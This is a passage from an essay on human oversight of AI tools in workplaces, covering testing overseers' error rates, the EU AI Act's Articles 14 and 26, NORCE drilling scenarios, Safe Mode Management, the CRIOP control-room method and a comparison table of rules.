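The supervisor would have to catch about 300 bad recommendations in a row to show the inspector that she misses fewer than 1%, because someone who misses 1% would still do this about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If one recommendation in ten were bad, she would have to judge 3,000, which would take 75 hours at ninety seconds each. She would also see far more faults than in normal work, which would probably keep her more alert than usual.

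The inspector would then need a pass mark, which the law does not provide. Langer and colleagues point out that some goals, such as fairness, have several definitions that no system can satisfy at once. Results from one workplace may not apply to another, and nobody has settled how often to repeat a test after a software update or a change of staff. A pass mark also requires people to agree on which outputs are wrong, and the university tutors never had that agreement.

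Langer and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, with an empirical test if the checklist gives an unclear result. But a fully ticked checklist gives a clear result even when oversight is poor. It would be safer to require an empirical test wherever a missed error could seriously hurt someone, whatever the checklist shows.

Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could justify its choice afterwards as the best available. Small companies may instead avoid useful systems because they cannot tell what the law requires. Standards bodies are working on this, but in May 2026 Vatn and Myklebust still found few standards on human factors in AI safety. They expect the next edition of IEC 61508, a widely used standard for safety-related control systems, to refer more clearly to AI and cybersecurity but to cover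 human factors mostly implicitly.

### Three drilling scenarios

Industry guidance covers the practical problem that the law leaves open, which is how a person takes over in time. In 2026 Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, published an account of research on automated drilling by the institute NORCE. The researchers used three "what if" scenarios:

- An autonomous drilling system acts on uncertain data, and the drillers know too little about what it is doing to intervene in time.
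- An AI system manages the pressure in a well while an operator supervises. The operator loses track of the situation because the display does not show clearly what the system's decisions are based on.
- Staff use a language model to plan drilling. The plan contains errors, and they misuse it because they don't understand the model's limitations.

The planning scenario is closest to the software engineer's work, since an error in a coding agent's plan may also go unnoticed until much later. All three scenarios are hypothetical, so they show how oversight could fail but not how often it does. They are research findings that Havtil has publicised, not rules that it enforces.

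The researchers recommend a method called Safe Mode Management. When something unexpected happens, the system moves to a temporary safe state instead of shutting down abruptly or handing everything to the operator at once, so she can work out what is wrong before she takes control. The plant operator may need far more than ninety seconds in a crisis. A better display alone might not save her enough time, but a safe holding state could give her that time if the process has one. Rodica Mihai, who led the account of the research, also warns that systems from different suppliers may assess the same situation differently, and asks how software could detect and flag such conflicts.

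### Checking the control room and the job

*CRIOP* (Johnsen, Thieme and colleagues, 2025) is a broader method for checking whether a control room can cope with normal work, faults and emergencies. Norwegian oil companies supported its development in the 1980s, and engineers have since used it for ships' bridges, drillers' cabins and remote operations. Operators, designers and managers work through checklists, then walk through realistic scenarios to see whether people could do what the design requires. The 2025 edition adds material on meaningful human control and an appendix of guidelines for human–AI collaboration by Barry Kirwan. Teams have already used it on an autonomous ferry in Stockholm and a remotely operated gas platform.

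One of its seven checklists covers job organisation. Under the leading question, the team defines who is responsible for what, including people who work elsewhere and those who must make sure others do their part. At the polymer plant, this should include whoever configured the recommendation tool. Another priority is to analyse the operators' tasks before settling the displays, procedures and division of duties. A plant that did so would have to work out what the operator can check in ninety seconds while those arrangements could still be changed.

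CRIOP usefully examines the job and the equipment together, but its value depends on whether managers act on the findings. Johnsen and colleagues acknowledge that companies still neglect human factors in development and operation. Johnsen and Park cite a 2015 finding that regulation has a lasting effect on companies' willingness to consider these issues. This is an argument for making some of the guidance compulsory.

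The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's safety regulator, has guidance on organisational change at major-hazard sites, where an accident could kill many people. It asks companies to assess changes to roles before making them. CRIOP similarly checks whether a change has gone through a formal management-of-change process. Such an assessment might have helped at Longford before Esso moved its engineers to Melbourne.

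AI tools make it easy to change a role without noticing. For example, moving the plant operator from approving recommendations to vetoing them might look like a minor software setting. A careful assessment would establish who covers for her when she leaves the screen, what the tool does if she doesn't respond, and whether she still has enough practice to take over from it. It should also examine any plan to remove an operator from the shift because the tool has reduced the work.

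### What each rule covers

The table compares what the rules and guidance contribute to an overseer's job. The last column shows whether an organisation could comply just by having a person present.

| Rule or guidance | Control | Goal clarity | Accountability | Is a person's presence enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers must be able to override and stop the system | Overseers must understand the output, but nobody has to define an acceptable error rate | Does not assign blame for missed errors | No |
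| AI Act, Article 26 | Overseers need authority and support, in unspecified amounts | Requires training, but no written oversight goal | Employers must monitor, report and suspend use | No |
| AI Act, literacy rule | None | General knowledge of AI, not of the oversight task | None | It does not require an overseer |
| Less specific laws, as in Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa | Require human involvement in some automated decisions | Little detail | Little detail | Possibly |
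| Just culture in European aviation | None | None | Limits punishment of front-line staff | It does not concern staffing |
| NORCE drilling research (advice) | Gives the operator time to take over | Recommends explaining the system's limits | None | No |
| CRIOP (advice) | Tests whether people can act in realistic scenarios | Asks teams to define responsibilities | Makes duties explicit but does not decide blame | No |
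| British guidance on organisational change | An assessment can reveal lost control | An assessment can reveal unclear duties | None | No |

The row for laws outside the EU is based on Langer and colleagues' brief description, so individual laws may be stricter than they appear there. Even the more demanding rules could in practice require little more than having a person present, if inspectors accept a signed training record as proof of competence and a button on the screen as proof of control.

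Goal clarity has the weakest legal support. Article 14 requires that the plant operator be able to reject a recommendation, and Article 26 requires that she have the authority to do so, but neither requires her employer to tell her how much energy saving would justify risking a spoiled batch. Her manager would have to decide that with the people who configured the tool, write it down, and give her enough time to apply it.
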